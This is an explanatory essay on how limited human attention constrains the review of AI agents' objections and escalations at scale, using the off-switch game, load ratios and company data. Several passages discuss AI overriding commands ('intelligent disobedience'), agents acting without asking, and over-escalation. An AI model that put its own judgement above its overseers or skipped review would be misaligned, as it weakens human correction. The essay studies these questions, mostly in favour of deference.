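# Human attention as the bottleneck on explaining AI disagreements at scale

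## Why an AI that defers needs someone to read its reasons

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone with some independence, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Agents sometimes judge that an instruction is a mistake. One way to handle this is for the agent to give its reasons and then abide by whatever the people in charge decide. Deferring does little harm if someone reads the reasons and changes course when they are good. But when thousands of agents run at once, reasons can arrive faster than people can read them, and human attention then limits how useful the explanations are.

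Suppose a company tells an agent to delete all customer records more than seven years old. Partway through, the agent finds forty files that mention a lawsuit. They may be under legal hold, meaning the company must preserve them as possible evidence. The company is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. The agent is one *instance*, a single running copy of a model, and hundreds of other copies may be clearing other archives at the same time. It stops and writes to the records manager that deleting the forty files could destroy evidence. That message is an *objection*, a statement by an AI that it disagrees with an instruction or decision, with its reasons. The agent also leaves the decision to the manager, which is an *escalation*. Objection and escalation often occur together, but an agent can escalate without objecting, by asking permission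 for a step it doesn't disagree with, or object without escalating, by logging its disagreement and continuing to delete.

The agent shows *deference* if it deletes the files after the manager replies that the hold has lapsed, even though it still thinks she is wrong. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, asks for roughly this. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. They go further on human oversight of AI, which they want Claude not to undermine even when it is confident in its reasoning. They argue that training is still imperfect, so any given model could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct these.

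Some researchers would give the AI more freedom to act on its disagreements. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, uses the example of guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to walk into traffic. Her account of intelligent disobedience, which builds on earlier work with Peter Stone, has five steps. In the archive case, the agent would keep track of a standing goal (the company should stay within the law), interpret the immediate instruction (delete old records), infer the plan behind it (clear storage by date), and check whether the plan conflicts with its goals. If it does, the agent would mediate, which can mean proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the command. But Mirsky would begin with settings where the AI fully shares its teammates' objectives, and she wants human designers to keep ultimate control.

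A guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car protects its handler even if the handler never learns why it stopped. An AI that defers gives up the ability to override a person's decision, so when it disagrees it can only make a proposal or ask a question, and both require someone to read and respond to them.

### The cost of a disagreement

Deference has an obvious price, which is that people will sometimes overrule an AI that was right. Explanation lowers the price, because a manager who learns of the lawsuit can withdraw her order. To see by how much, take all the cases in which an AI disagrees with its principal, and let

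- *a* be the share of them in which the AI is right;
- *L* be the loss from overruling it when it is right;
- *M* be the loss from yielding to it when it is wrong;
- *q* be the chance that its explanation changes the decision when it is right, and *q′* the same chance when it is wrong;
- *c* be the cost of reading the explanation and waiting for an answer.

The expected loss per disagreement is then

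*a*(1 − *q*)*L* + (1 − *a*)*q′M* + *c*

The term *a*(1 − *q*)*L* covers sound objections that fail. For example, the files really were under hold, but nobody accepted the objection and the evidence is gone. The term (1 − *a*)*q′M* covers mistaken objections that succeed. For example, the lawsuit ended years ago and privacy law requires deletion, but a persuasive message leads the manager to keep personal data she should have erased. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots that refuse orders. The robots are sometimes wrong, and in some cases their operators should not accept the refusal. A more persuasive AI therefore does not necessarily reduce the loss, because it raises *q* but may also raise *q′*.

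Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent is right in 30% of disagreements, destroying evidence costs $100,000, wrongly keeping data costs $10,000, and reading and waiting cost $1,000. An agent that defers in silence loses an average of $30,000 per disagreement. If it explains itself, and its explanations succeed 80% of the time when sound and 20% of the time when mistaken, the average loss falls to $8,400. An agent that simply acted on its own view would lose $7,000, so deference with good explanations costs only $1,400 more. That seems a reasonable price for the chance to catch an AI whose judgement or values have gone wrong, a benefit these figures leave out. If sound explanations succeed only 41% of the time and nothing else changes, the loss is $20,100, which is $13,100 more than if the agent acted on its own view.

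If *q* and *q′* are equal, a mistaken objection is as likely to succeed as a sound one. Leaving *c* aside, the expected loss is then a weighted average of the losses from always overruling the AI and always yielding to it, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. With the numbers above, a manager who flips a coin has an expected loss of $18,500, halfway between $30,000 and $7,000, and the company also pays for her time. A human decision therefore adds value only through the gap between *q* and *q′*. A reader who stops examining the case closes that gap, whether she habitually accepts objections or dismisses them.

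Simulations of a related problem suggest how accurate the reader has to be. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes an environmental case study in which a classifier passes doubtful cases to a simulated reviewer. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. With a deferral rule that assumed a perfect reviewer, accuracy fell to 91.3% when the reviewer was right 90% of the time and rose to 93.6% when the reviewer was right 95% of the time. The reviewer was checking doubtful classifications, not an AI's objections, and the break-even point will differ elsewhere. The benefit of review also depended on the cost of a missed case. When that cost was low, review cost slightly more than full automation, but when it was twenty times as high, review was 78% cheaper.

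The cost *c* looks small for one objection but grows with repetition. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on when an AI will accept correction, describes a household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. The owner must listen and think each time while the robot waits, and the best-performing robot will not always ask. *c* is also not really separate from *q*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, treats reviewers' attention as one finite pool, so escalations over routine actions use up attention needed for dangerous ones.

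### Four stages between an objection and a changed decision

A sound objection must get through four steps before it changes anything, and *q* is easier to think about when split into those steps. The objection must pass triage, which decides which objections a person reads. If a person or AI system summarises it, the summary must keep its decisive point. Someone must read it closely enough to recognise that it is sound. And the answer must come in time. In the archive example, the message might sit in a low-priority folder, reach the manager as "agent reports possible issue with some files", get a reflexive "proceed", or get a careful reply the morning after the deletion ran.

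If each of four independent stages succeeds 80% of the time, the objection changes the decision in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of cases, or about 41%. The 80% is illustrative rather than measured, and the stages may not be independent. If the same objections tend to fail at every stage, perhaps because they are badly written, the overall figure could be as high as 80%. If each stage instead loses a different fifth of the objections, only 20% get through. Under independence, a company that wants 80% overall needs nearly 95% at every stage. Perfecting one stage while the others stay at 80% raises the total only to 51%.

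A crowded queue or a late answer stops good and bad objections alike, so it lowers both *q* and *q′*. A reader who checks the court docket, however, will accept the sound objection and reject the mistaken one. Of the stages, this close reading contributes most to the gap between *q* and *q′*, and it also takes the most human time.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for human review of software that AI models write and test. Its conditions for effective review include competence, time, information and vigilance, and it gives a way to check each one. To check time, one compares how long reviewers take with how long they have, and to check vigilance, one plants known faults and counts how many they catch. An operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing, even if review is part of the documented process. Information corresponds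 to what the summary preserves, and competence and vigilance both affect the reading. Triage has no clear counterpart in the list, perhaps because the conditions apply to a reviewer who already has the case.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard theoretical account of why an AI should defer. In its model, a robot is considering an action but does not know the action's value to a human, *U*. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (value zero), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the human, and the human knows *U*.

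The robot does better to wait for the human's decision because that decision carries information about whether the action is good. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 70% chance of being worth +5 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.5 on average. A rational human will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 5, or 3.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

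The paper also considers a human whose choice has nothing to do with *U*. To the robot, she is a random event, like a lightning strike, and waiting is worth some average of the values of acting and switching off. The result about coin-flipping managers is another form of this. In the example, if the human approves half of all requests at random, waiting is worth 0.25, half of what the robot gets by acting.

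Real people are mostly somewhere in between, so the value of waiting depends heavily on what they do with requests they haven't read. Suppose the human reads a fraction *r* of requests and judges those correctly. If she approves everything else, waiting is worth 0.5 + 3*r*, which still beats acting, but the advantage shrinks in proportion as she reads less. If she refuses everything else, waiting is worth 3.5*r*, and the robot does better to act without asking once she reads fewer than one request in seven. Any loss from asking itself lowers the value of waiting in both cases.

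The paper itself assumes a milder kind of human error, modeling a noisily rational human who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when much is. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) derives an exact limit for that model. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures the human's irrationality, the robot prefers waiting only when |*μ*| is at most *σ*²/2*β*. With *σ* at 10, the robot defers to a human with *β* = 5 for means between −10 and +10. At *β* = 20 the range narrows to ±2.5, though the human would still let through an action worth −100 less than 1% of the time. An inattentive human offers no such protection, because an unread warning about a catastrophe gets the same answer as an unread warning about a typo. The noisy model therefore probably overestimates how reliable a busy overseer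 is when the stakes are highest.

Agrawal and colleagues focused mainly on groups. They found that agents that would each defer when alone can stop deferring when they act together, if the value of their joint actions is not the sum of the values of their separate actions. This is a concern for anyone running many instances.

### When the AI holds the missing fact

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything relevant, and the robot defers in order to learn from her. In the archive case, the agent knows about the lawsuit but the records manager does not. Unless she reads the agent's message, her decision carries no information about the lawsuit, which is the one fact that matters.

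*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation with an example that also involves deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the AI knows which of the two the deletion code suits. Running the code is worth +3 if the code and system are both old and +5 if both are new. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system (−1), and new code crashes the old system (−5). All four combinations are equally likely. If the AI always waits and the human decides using only what she knows, the pair averages 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and waits only with new code, they average 1.75, so always deferring is not the best policy even though the human is perfectly rational.

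If the AI can report which code it has, the difficulty goes away. The human can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the AI loses nothing by always deferring. Garber and colleagues prove this in general: when an AI can convey everything it has observed, at least one optimal policy has it always defer. This is the strongest formal support for the idea that explanation lets an AI defer with little loss, but it assumes the human can take in the whole message without any time or effort. There is no such guarantee when the AI can convey only part of what it has observed, as when a person has two minutes for each objection. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one extra possible message moves it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

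Asking a human for approval can be useless if she does not treat the request as new information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that has detected a broken shelf bracket. Retrieving the item has a payoff of +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator, who cannot see the bracket, puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. She therefore expects a payoff of +49 and would let the retrieval go ahead even if the robot asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 and the robot can foresee that it would change nothing, so it retrieves the item without asking and the shelf collapses. If she had understood a request as a sign that the robot had found something, she would have stopped the retrieval.

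In this model, inattention leads to fewer objections rather than ignored ones, and an overseer could easily mistake the silence for agreement. Tong proposes making requests credible, or scarce enough to be informative. Otherwise the operator may still learn, but by watching loads fall.

### Obeying a person who makes mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the same problem over many rounds. A human gives a robot a series of orders, and the robot can either follow each one literally or infer what she wants from all the orders so far and act on that. They call the extra value from the second approach the autonomy advantage. The best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. The more she errs, the larger the autonomy advantage is in the long run, but the longer it takes to appear, because erratic orders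 are poor evidence of what she wants.

When a manager confirms an order without reading the agent's objection, the order is erratic in this sense. It is more often wrong, so obeying it does more harm, and the agent also learns less from it. A manager who checks the court docket before replying "proceed" has told the agent something about which holds matter to the company, but one who replies reflexively has told it almost nothing, and the agent may be unable to tell the two replies apart.

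Agents still should not start overruling people who do not read their reasons, because the autonomy advantage depends on the robot having a roughly correct picture of what people care about. In simulations where the robot's model left out some of the features that mattered to the human, the robot disobeyed too often, and acting on its own inferences could do worse than plain obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. An agent that follows this advice deletes the forty files when the manager confirms the order, whether or not she opened its message, and the company bears the loss if the hold was real.

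## How many objections arrive and how many people can read

The records manager in the archive example had one message to read. If her company runs two hundred agents, any of them can object at any time, but she has no more hours in which to read. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, described the general problem in his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*. He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In his view, a new computer or department saves an organisation attention only if it absorbs more of the information that others used to handle than it sends out. An agent that reads ten thousand files for the manager and sends her one message easily does this, but one that writes to her about files nobody would have opened adds to her load, even if its messages are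 useful.

### The load ratio

The *load ratio* is the review time that objections demand per day, divided by the review time that people have available per day:

load ratio = (agents × decisions per agent × share of decisions objected to × minutes per objection) ÷ (reviewers × minutes available per reviewer)

As an invented example, suppose 200 agents each make 40 decisions a day and object to 2% of them, which makes 160 objections a day. If a reviewer takes six minutes to read each objection, check the facts and answer, she needs 16 hours to handle them all. She has four hours, enough to settle 40, so the load ratio is 4.

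When the ratio is below 1, the reviewer can settle every objection, though some still wait when several arrive together. At a ratio of 4, she can settle at most a quarter of them. The other 120 pile up each day, leaving 600 unanswered by Friday evening. A second reviewer would halve the ratio but still leave 80 unanswered each day. To bring the ratio down to 1, the company would need four reviewers, 50 agents instead of 200, an objection rate of 0.5%, or objections that take 90 seconds each.

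All this lowers *q*, the chance that a sound objection changes the decision. If the reviewer picks 40 of the 160 objections at random, only 25% get through triage, and *q* falls from the earlier 41% to about 13%, even though she reads as carefully as before.

Because the factors multiply, moderate changes in several of them have a large joint effect:

| Change from the example | Objections per day | Load ratio | Most she can settle |
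|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 4 | 25% |
| 1,000 agents instead of 200 | 800 | 20 | 5% |
| Agents work 2.5 times as fast | 400 | 10 | 10% |
| Agents object to 5% of decisions | 400 | 10 | 10% |
| Each objection takes 10 minutes | 160 | 6.7 | 15% |
| All four changes | 5,000 | 208 | 0.5% |

The speed-up in the table is Anthropic's figure for a fast mode of its Opus 4.6 model, given in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), but faster output may not produce proportionally more decisions. The number of agents is probably the easiest factor to change, since a company can start another thousand copies in an afternoon but cannot hire and train reviewers that quickly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, lists oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one of the ways such systems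 fail.

Longer explanations may be more convincing, but they leave time for fewer objections. Suppose 30% of objections are sound, and a six-minute explanation of a sound objection persuades the reviewer 80% of the time. In four hours she settles 40 objections, of which 12 are sound, and changes about 9.6 decisions for the better. With ten-minute explanations that succeed 90% of the time, she settles 24 and improves about 6.5 decisions. With two-minute explanations that succeed half the time, she settles 120 and improves 18. When far more objections arrive than reviewers can read, the best length is therefore the one that improves the most decisions per minute of reading, which may be shorter than the most convincing length. The calculation leaves out mistaken objections, which a hurried reader may also accept more often.

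A low load ratio isn't always a good sign. A company full of robots like Tong's, which don't ask when asking would change nothing, would have a ratio near zero.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The most detailed measurements of this kind of load come from Anthropic, which both makes agents and uses them heavily. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied how the company's staff work with Claude. They combined employment records, logs of AI use, output measures for different jobs, staff surveys, calendars, Slack message patterns, interviewers' scorecards for job candidates, and interviews with 17 employees.

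By August 2026, agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and 19 in the research organisation. These ratios depend on how hours were counted. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains the method. For agents, the researchers counted only interactive sessions that an employee had started, including helper agents' time and excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. For employees, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. Six to one therefore means about 240 agent hours per employee per week.

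Agent hours first exceeded human hours in March. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study, notes that the March comparison also included agents running on their own, while the August figure covers only agents that employees were directing. With independent agents included, the August ratio was presumably higher than six to one.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take employees to read everything their agents wrote. They took the output of interactive sessions in tokens (the word fragments that language models produce), converted it at 0.75 words per token, and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results for four groups of departments. Dividing by the hours available turns them into load ratios:

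| Department | Weekly hours to read all agent output | Load ratio, reading 40 hours a week | Load ratio, reading 20 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 0.65 | 1.3 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 10.6 | 21.2 |

At the assumed rates, roughly 6.4 million words of objections arrive each week, and reading them would take 424 hours. A week has 168 hours, so an engineer reading around the clock could read about 40% of them.

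The 424-hour figure for engineers at Anthropic covers all output, including code, drafts and answers to questions, and most of that output probably needs no human reply. If one word in a hundred belonged to an objection, an engineer could read all the objections in a little over four hours a week, but checking whether they are true would take longer. At 250 words a minute, a 300-word objection takes 72 seconds to read, and most of the six minutes in the earlier example is spent on checking it.

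*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person, or four minutes for each minute of work. The title quotes an employee's description of managing agents. The 80% measures elapsed time, not lost work. An agent may be idle while its owner reads its last answer, works with another agent, or is away from her desk. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle copy of a model costs far less than an idle engineer, so a company could sensibly start more agents than its staff can keep up with. For objections, the important question is whether the disputed action also waits for a person.

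Employees responded by spending more effort on managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It includes writing specifications for groups of agents, building dashboards to monitor them, having one agent check another's output and setting up an agent to sort other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) gives the 22% as a share of employees' time, but the figure comes from an automatic classifier that labelled a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and nobody timed the work. If managing agents does take up more of the day, employees may have less time to read agents' objections. The load ratio would then rise both because more objections arrive and because people can read fewer of them.

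One engineer complained that agents are bad at showing which requests are urgent. In the engineer's comparison, some announce "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency" as urgently as one that has cut its finger and is bleeding. Hochstein connects this to an older finding from automation research that a machine needs some model of what the people around it are doing and what they already know to work well in a team. An agent that doesn't know its owner is dealing with an outage can't tell that its question about a file name should wait. If every message sounds equally urgent, the reader has to open each one to find out whether it matters, which adds minutes to even trivial objections.

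All of this evidence comes from one company, Anthropic, which is unusual in that it sells the agents in question and tripled in size over the year. It did not release the raw data, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers who spoke to the *Guardian* questioned the motives behind the study and its framing ahead of the company's expected stock-market listing. The direction of the findings still seems plausible, because agent output can grow much faster than anyone's reading speed, but the exact figures are poor guides to what a bank or a hospital should expect.

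### How often agents stop to ask

An earlier Anthropic study comes closer to counting objections because it recorded when agents stopped to consult a person. It covered about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), and experienced users about 9%.

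Agents stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Another 21% were to collect diagnostic information or test results, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for passwords or access, and 11% to get approval before acting. Objection is not a listed reason, though the first group may include some objections, since an agent that dislikes an instruction can present its own plan as one of the options. About 8% of stops are unexplained, and Claude itself did the sorting. The study is therefore reasonable evidence of how often agents need an answer, but very weak evidence of how often they disagree.

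The interruptions offer a rough check on the 2% objection rate in the example. People gave missing context or corrections as the reason for 32% of their interruptions. If they interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, they did so for one of these reasons in roughly 1.6% to 2.9% of turns. The 2% rate would be about right if agents disagreed with people about as often as people correct agents. That assumption is very uncertain, and a turn may contain many decisions.

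New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. They also interrupted more often as they gained experience, so Anthropic suggests they had moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in. This saves a lot of attention, but it works best when problems are visible from outside. Someone watching the archive job would see files disappearing on schedule, but she couldn't learn about the lawsuit from the list of file names.

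People were also less involved in harder work. In a separate sample of individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The drop is partly because hard tasks have too many steps for anyone to approve each one. But together with the Claude Code data, the drop suggests that agents have the most questions on work where people are least likely to be present.

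Better models may need less help. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. With 39% fewer interventions per session, a 64% rise in the number of sessions would bring the total back to its August level. Agent use at Anthropic has grown a great deal since December.

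### Many copies, few opinions

The load ratio treats 160 objections as 160 separate pieces of work, but often they will overlap. Copies of one model have the same training and, given similar files and instructions, will tend to notice the same problems and make the same mistakes. If a new rule tells 200 agents to delete old records, dozens may object within the hour for the same reason.

Suppose the 160 objections contain only 30 distinct points. Reading each point once would take the reviewer three hours and reduce the load ratio from 4 to 0.75. But she first has to identify the other 130 objections as repeats, which at 30 seconds each takes another 65 minutes and raises the ratio to about 1.02. Software can merge duplicates before she sees them, but it might merge two cases that differ in one important fact.

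Repetition also makes an objection look better supported than it is. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 10% chance that her order is mistaken, and that one objection triples the odds. Her estimate should rise to 25%. A second objection from an independent source would raise it to 50%, and a third to 75%. But if the second and third come from copies that read the same file and reasoned the same way, they add no new evidence, and her estimate should stay at 25% however many such objections arrive.

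Real copies will usually fall somewhere between identical and independent. Statisticians have a standard formula for this. If *n* sources are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, together they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent sources. A hundred copies with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two, and adding a million more copies would not take the total above two. The right value of *r* for objections will vary with the model and the task, and these two values are only illustrations.

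The number of objections is still useful information. If forty agents working in forty different archives each find files under legal hold, each adds new evidence even though they all reason the same way. The manager shouldn't become forty times as confident that the agents understand the law, but she has learned that the problem affects forty archives, so she stands to lose much more by ignoring it. It would help if each agent separated its argument, which may be a copy, from the facts it found itself.

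Copies of a model also tend to stay silent about the same things. If one copy doesn't recognise a reference to a lawsuit, the others may miss it as well, so a hundred agents that raise no objection may be barely more reassuring than one.

### AI-found software flaws

There is no public record yet of people being overloaded by AI objections, but there is one of people being overloaded by security reports. When an AI reports a software flaw, it makes a claim and gives reasons, as it would in an objection, and a person has to check the claim before acting on it. But the AI is not disagreeing with an instruction, and the person must usually write and test a fix as well as judge the claim.

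In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), written for the security company VulnCheck, reviews this ledger. On November 2 the ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them labeled "fixed". In the eight weeks since Garrity's previous review, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings, about 215 a day, and 15 fixes, about one every four days.

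Duplicates had meanwhile risen from 2 to 1,670. Garrity attributes this to delays, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the same flaw. A slow queue can thus create extra work, because people have to recognise and close reports that are no longer needed.

The gap between 37,966 and 217 exaggerates the problem. Most of the findings had apparently not reached the maintainers, the people who look after the software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not yet marked as fixed. The 217 is also probably too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger only in occasional batches and Garrity found 442 published flaws credited to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the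 end of November Anthropic had counted 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and 629 confirmed repairs, or about one repair for every eight flaws.

They also average about seven or eight flaws per project, which seems a modest number. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the review with Anthropic's own figures, concludes that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a reading the figures do not support. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. The average doesn't show how heavy the load is for any one project, since seven reports may be easy for a paid security team but take a volunteer a month of evenings.

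Much of the queue seems to have formed before the AI's findings reached the maintainers, while people were checking them. Garrity argues that having humans check every finding "clearly didn't scale". In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service for open-source projects, which he thinks moves the checking to the maintainers. That can shorten Anthropic's queue without reducing the total human work.

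The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, examined about four reports from OSS Scanner for every vulnerability they confirmed. Of 34 published reports, they decided that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and had yet to assess nine. The true positive rate was therefore 24% among the reports they had judged, compared with 94.2% in Anthropic's ledger. The two figures cover different samples, and a report that curl rejected as a vulnerability may still have described an ordinary bug. But a rejected report can take as long to check as a confirmed one, so the share of AI reports that are correct affects the reader's workload almost as much as the number of reports does.

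## Choosing which objections a person should read

A reviewer who receives sixteen hours' worth of objections a day and has four hours to read them must leave most of them unread. Triage, or choosing which ones to read, starts with the agents, because an agent that notices a possible problem has to decide whether to take up a person's time with it.

### When an agent should ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this decision. Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right if it acts on its own judgement, *c* the cost of a person's time if it escalates, and *L* the loss if it acts and is wrong. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*)*L* and escalating costs *c*, so the agent should escalate when

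*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If a person's time costs $5 and an error costs $100, the threshold is 0.95. An agent that is 90% sure expects to lose $10 by acting, so it should escalate. One that is 97% sure expects to lose $3, so it should go ahead. The rule also applies to objections if *p* is the chance that the instruction is right. With these costs, an agent should raise a doubt even about an instruction it thinks is 90% likely to be right.

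The rule assumes that the person always gets the answer right. If she corrects only a fraction *q* of the errors, escalating prevents less loss and the threshold becomes 1 − *c*/(*qL*). Four stages that each work 80% of the time give a *q* of 41%, which lowers the threshold to about 0.88, so the agent that is 90% sure should go ahead.

The $5 is the reviewer's pay for the time she spends. That is the right price if she would otherwise have nothing to read. When she has more objections than she can handle, reading one means leaving another unread, so the price of her time is what reading the other objection would have saved. If that is $30, the threshold falls to 1 − 30/100, or 0.70. An agent that is 80% sure still expects to lose $20 by acting, but its message would displace one that would have saved $30. An agent can't work out this price from its own task, so the company has to supply the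 price and update it as the queue grows or shrinks.

### How much models differ

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would judge a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. In most runs, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical predictor was in similar cases. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case.

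From these choices they estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. If a model follows the threshold rule, this figure also implies how costly it takes an error to be compared with a person's time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, as a multiple of the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
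| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

GPT-5-mini tended to act on yes-or-no predictions that were barely better than a coin flip. By the same estimate, Llama 3.3 and Mixtral would escalate most cases even if the prediction were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. A company that replaced one model with another could therefore see its load ratio rise or fall sharply even if the work stayed the same. These were simple predictions rather than objections, and newer models may behave differently, so a company would be wise to measure its own agents before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

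The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Without the hint about accuracy, their escalation rates implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on toxic comments.

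Instructions helped somewhat. The researchers told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which puts the right threshold at 75%. Qwen3.5-9B then made the right choice 64% of the time, up from 62%. When the models could also reason at length first, Qwen3.5-9B reached 79% and GPT-5-mini reached 87%. Training worked better. After training on worked examples of how to weigh possible errors against escalating, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in the training examples.

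However, the trained model depended on the hint. Without it, the model made up a wrong accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the formula correctly to that figure. At a cost ratio of four, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. So it seems fairly easy to teach a model the arithmetic for deciding when to escalate, but much harder to give it a reliable value of *p*. An agent that has found a possible legal hold will rarely have a statistical predictor to supply that value.

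### Asking too little and asking too much

An agent can ask for input too rarely or too often. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) includes both errors in a taxonomy built from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents. *Under-escalation* means taking a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and *over-escalation* means asking when the agent should have gone ahead. Of the 6,623 failures the paper's classifier found in the posts, 4.2% were under-escalation and 1.2% were over-escalation.

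This doesn't show that asking too little is more common among agents than asking too much, because people tend to post about dramatic failures. Mittal and colleagues also showed descriptions of failures to 73 experienced users and asked which ones they had encountered. Their answers barely correlated with how often each failure appeared on Reddit.

The users rated over-escalation among the least serious failures, at 1.9 out of 5, and under-escalation among those that were both severe and hard to notice. That makes sense for someone supervising her own agents, because a needless question takes a few seconds of her time, but she may lose a database if an agent fails to ask. Needless questions do more harm to a reviewer at a load ratio of 4, because they keep her from opening other messages, and she can't easily notice what she missed in them.

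### A rule for ranking objections

Once objections have arrived, the aim is to spend each minute of reading where it prevents the most loss. This suggests ranking them by

(chance that reading changes the decision × loss averted if it does) ÷ minutes of reading

Here are five invented objections, listed from the largest possible loss to the smallest:

| Objection | Loss averted | Chance that reading changes the decision | Minutes | Expected saving per minute |
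|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new storage supplier could fail and lose the whole archive | $5,000,000 | 0.2% | 60 | $167 |
| Tonight's migration could corrupt the customer database | $1,000,000 | 2% | 20 | $1,000 |
| Forty files due for deletion may be under legal hold | $100,000 | 24% | 6 | $4,000 |
| The payroll run uses last year's pay rates | $20,000 | 60% | 2 | $6,000 |
| A customer mailing links to a dead page | $2,000 | 90% | 1 | $1,800 |

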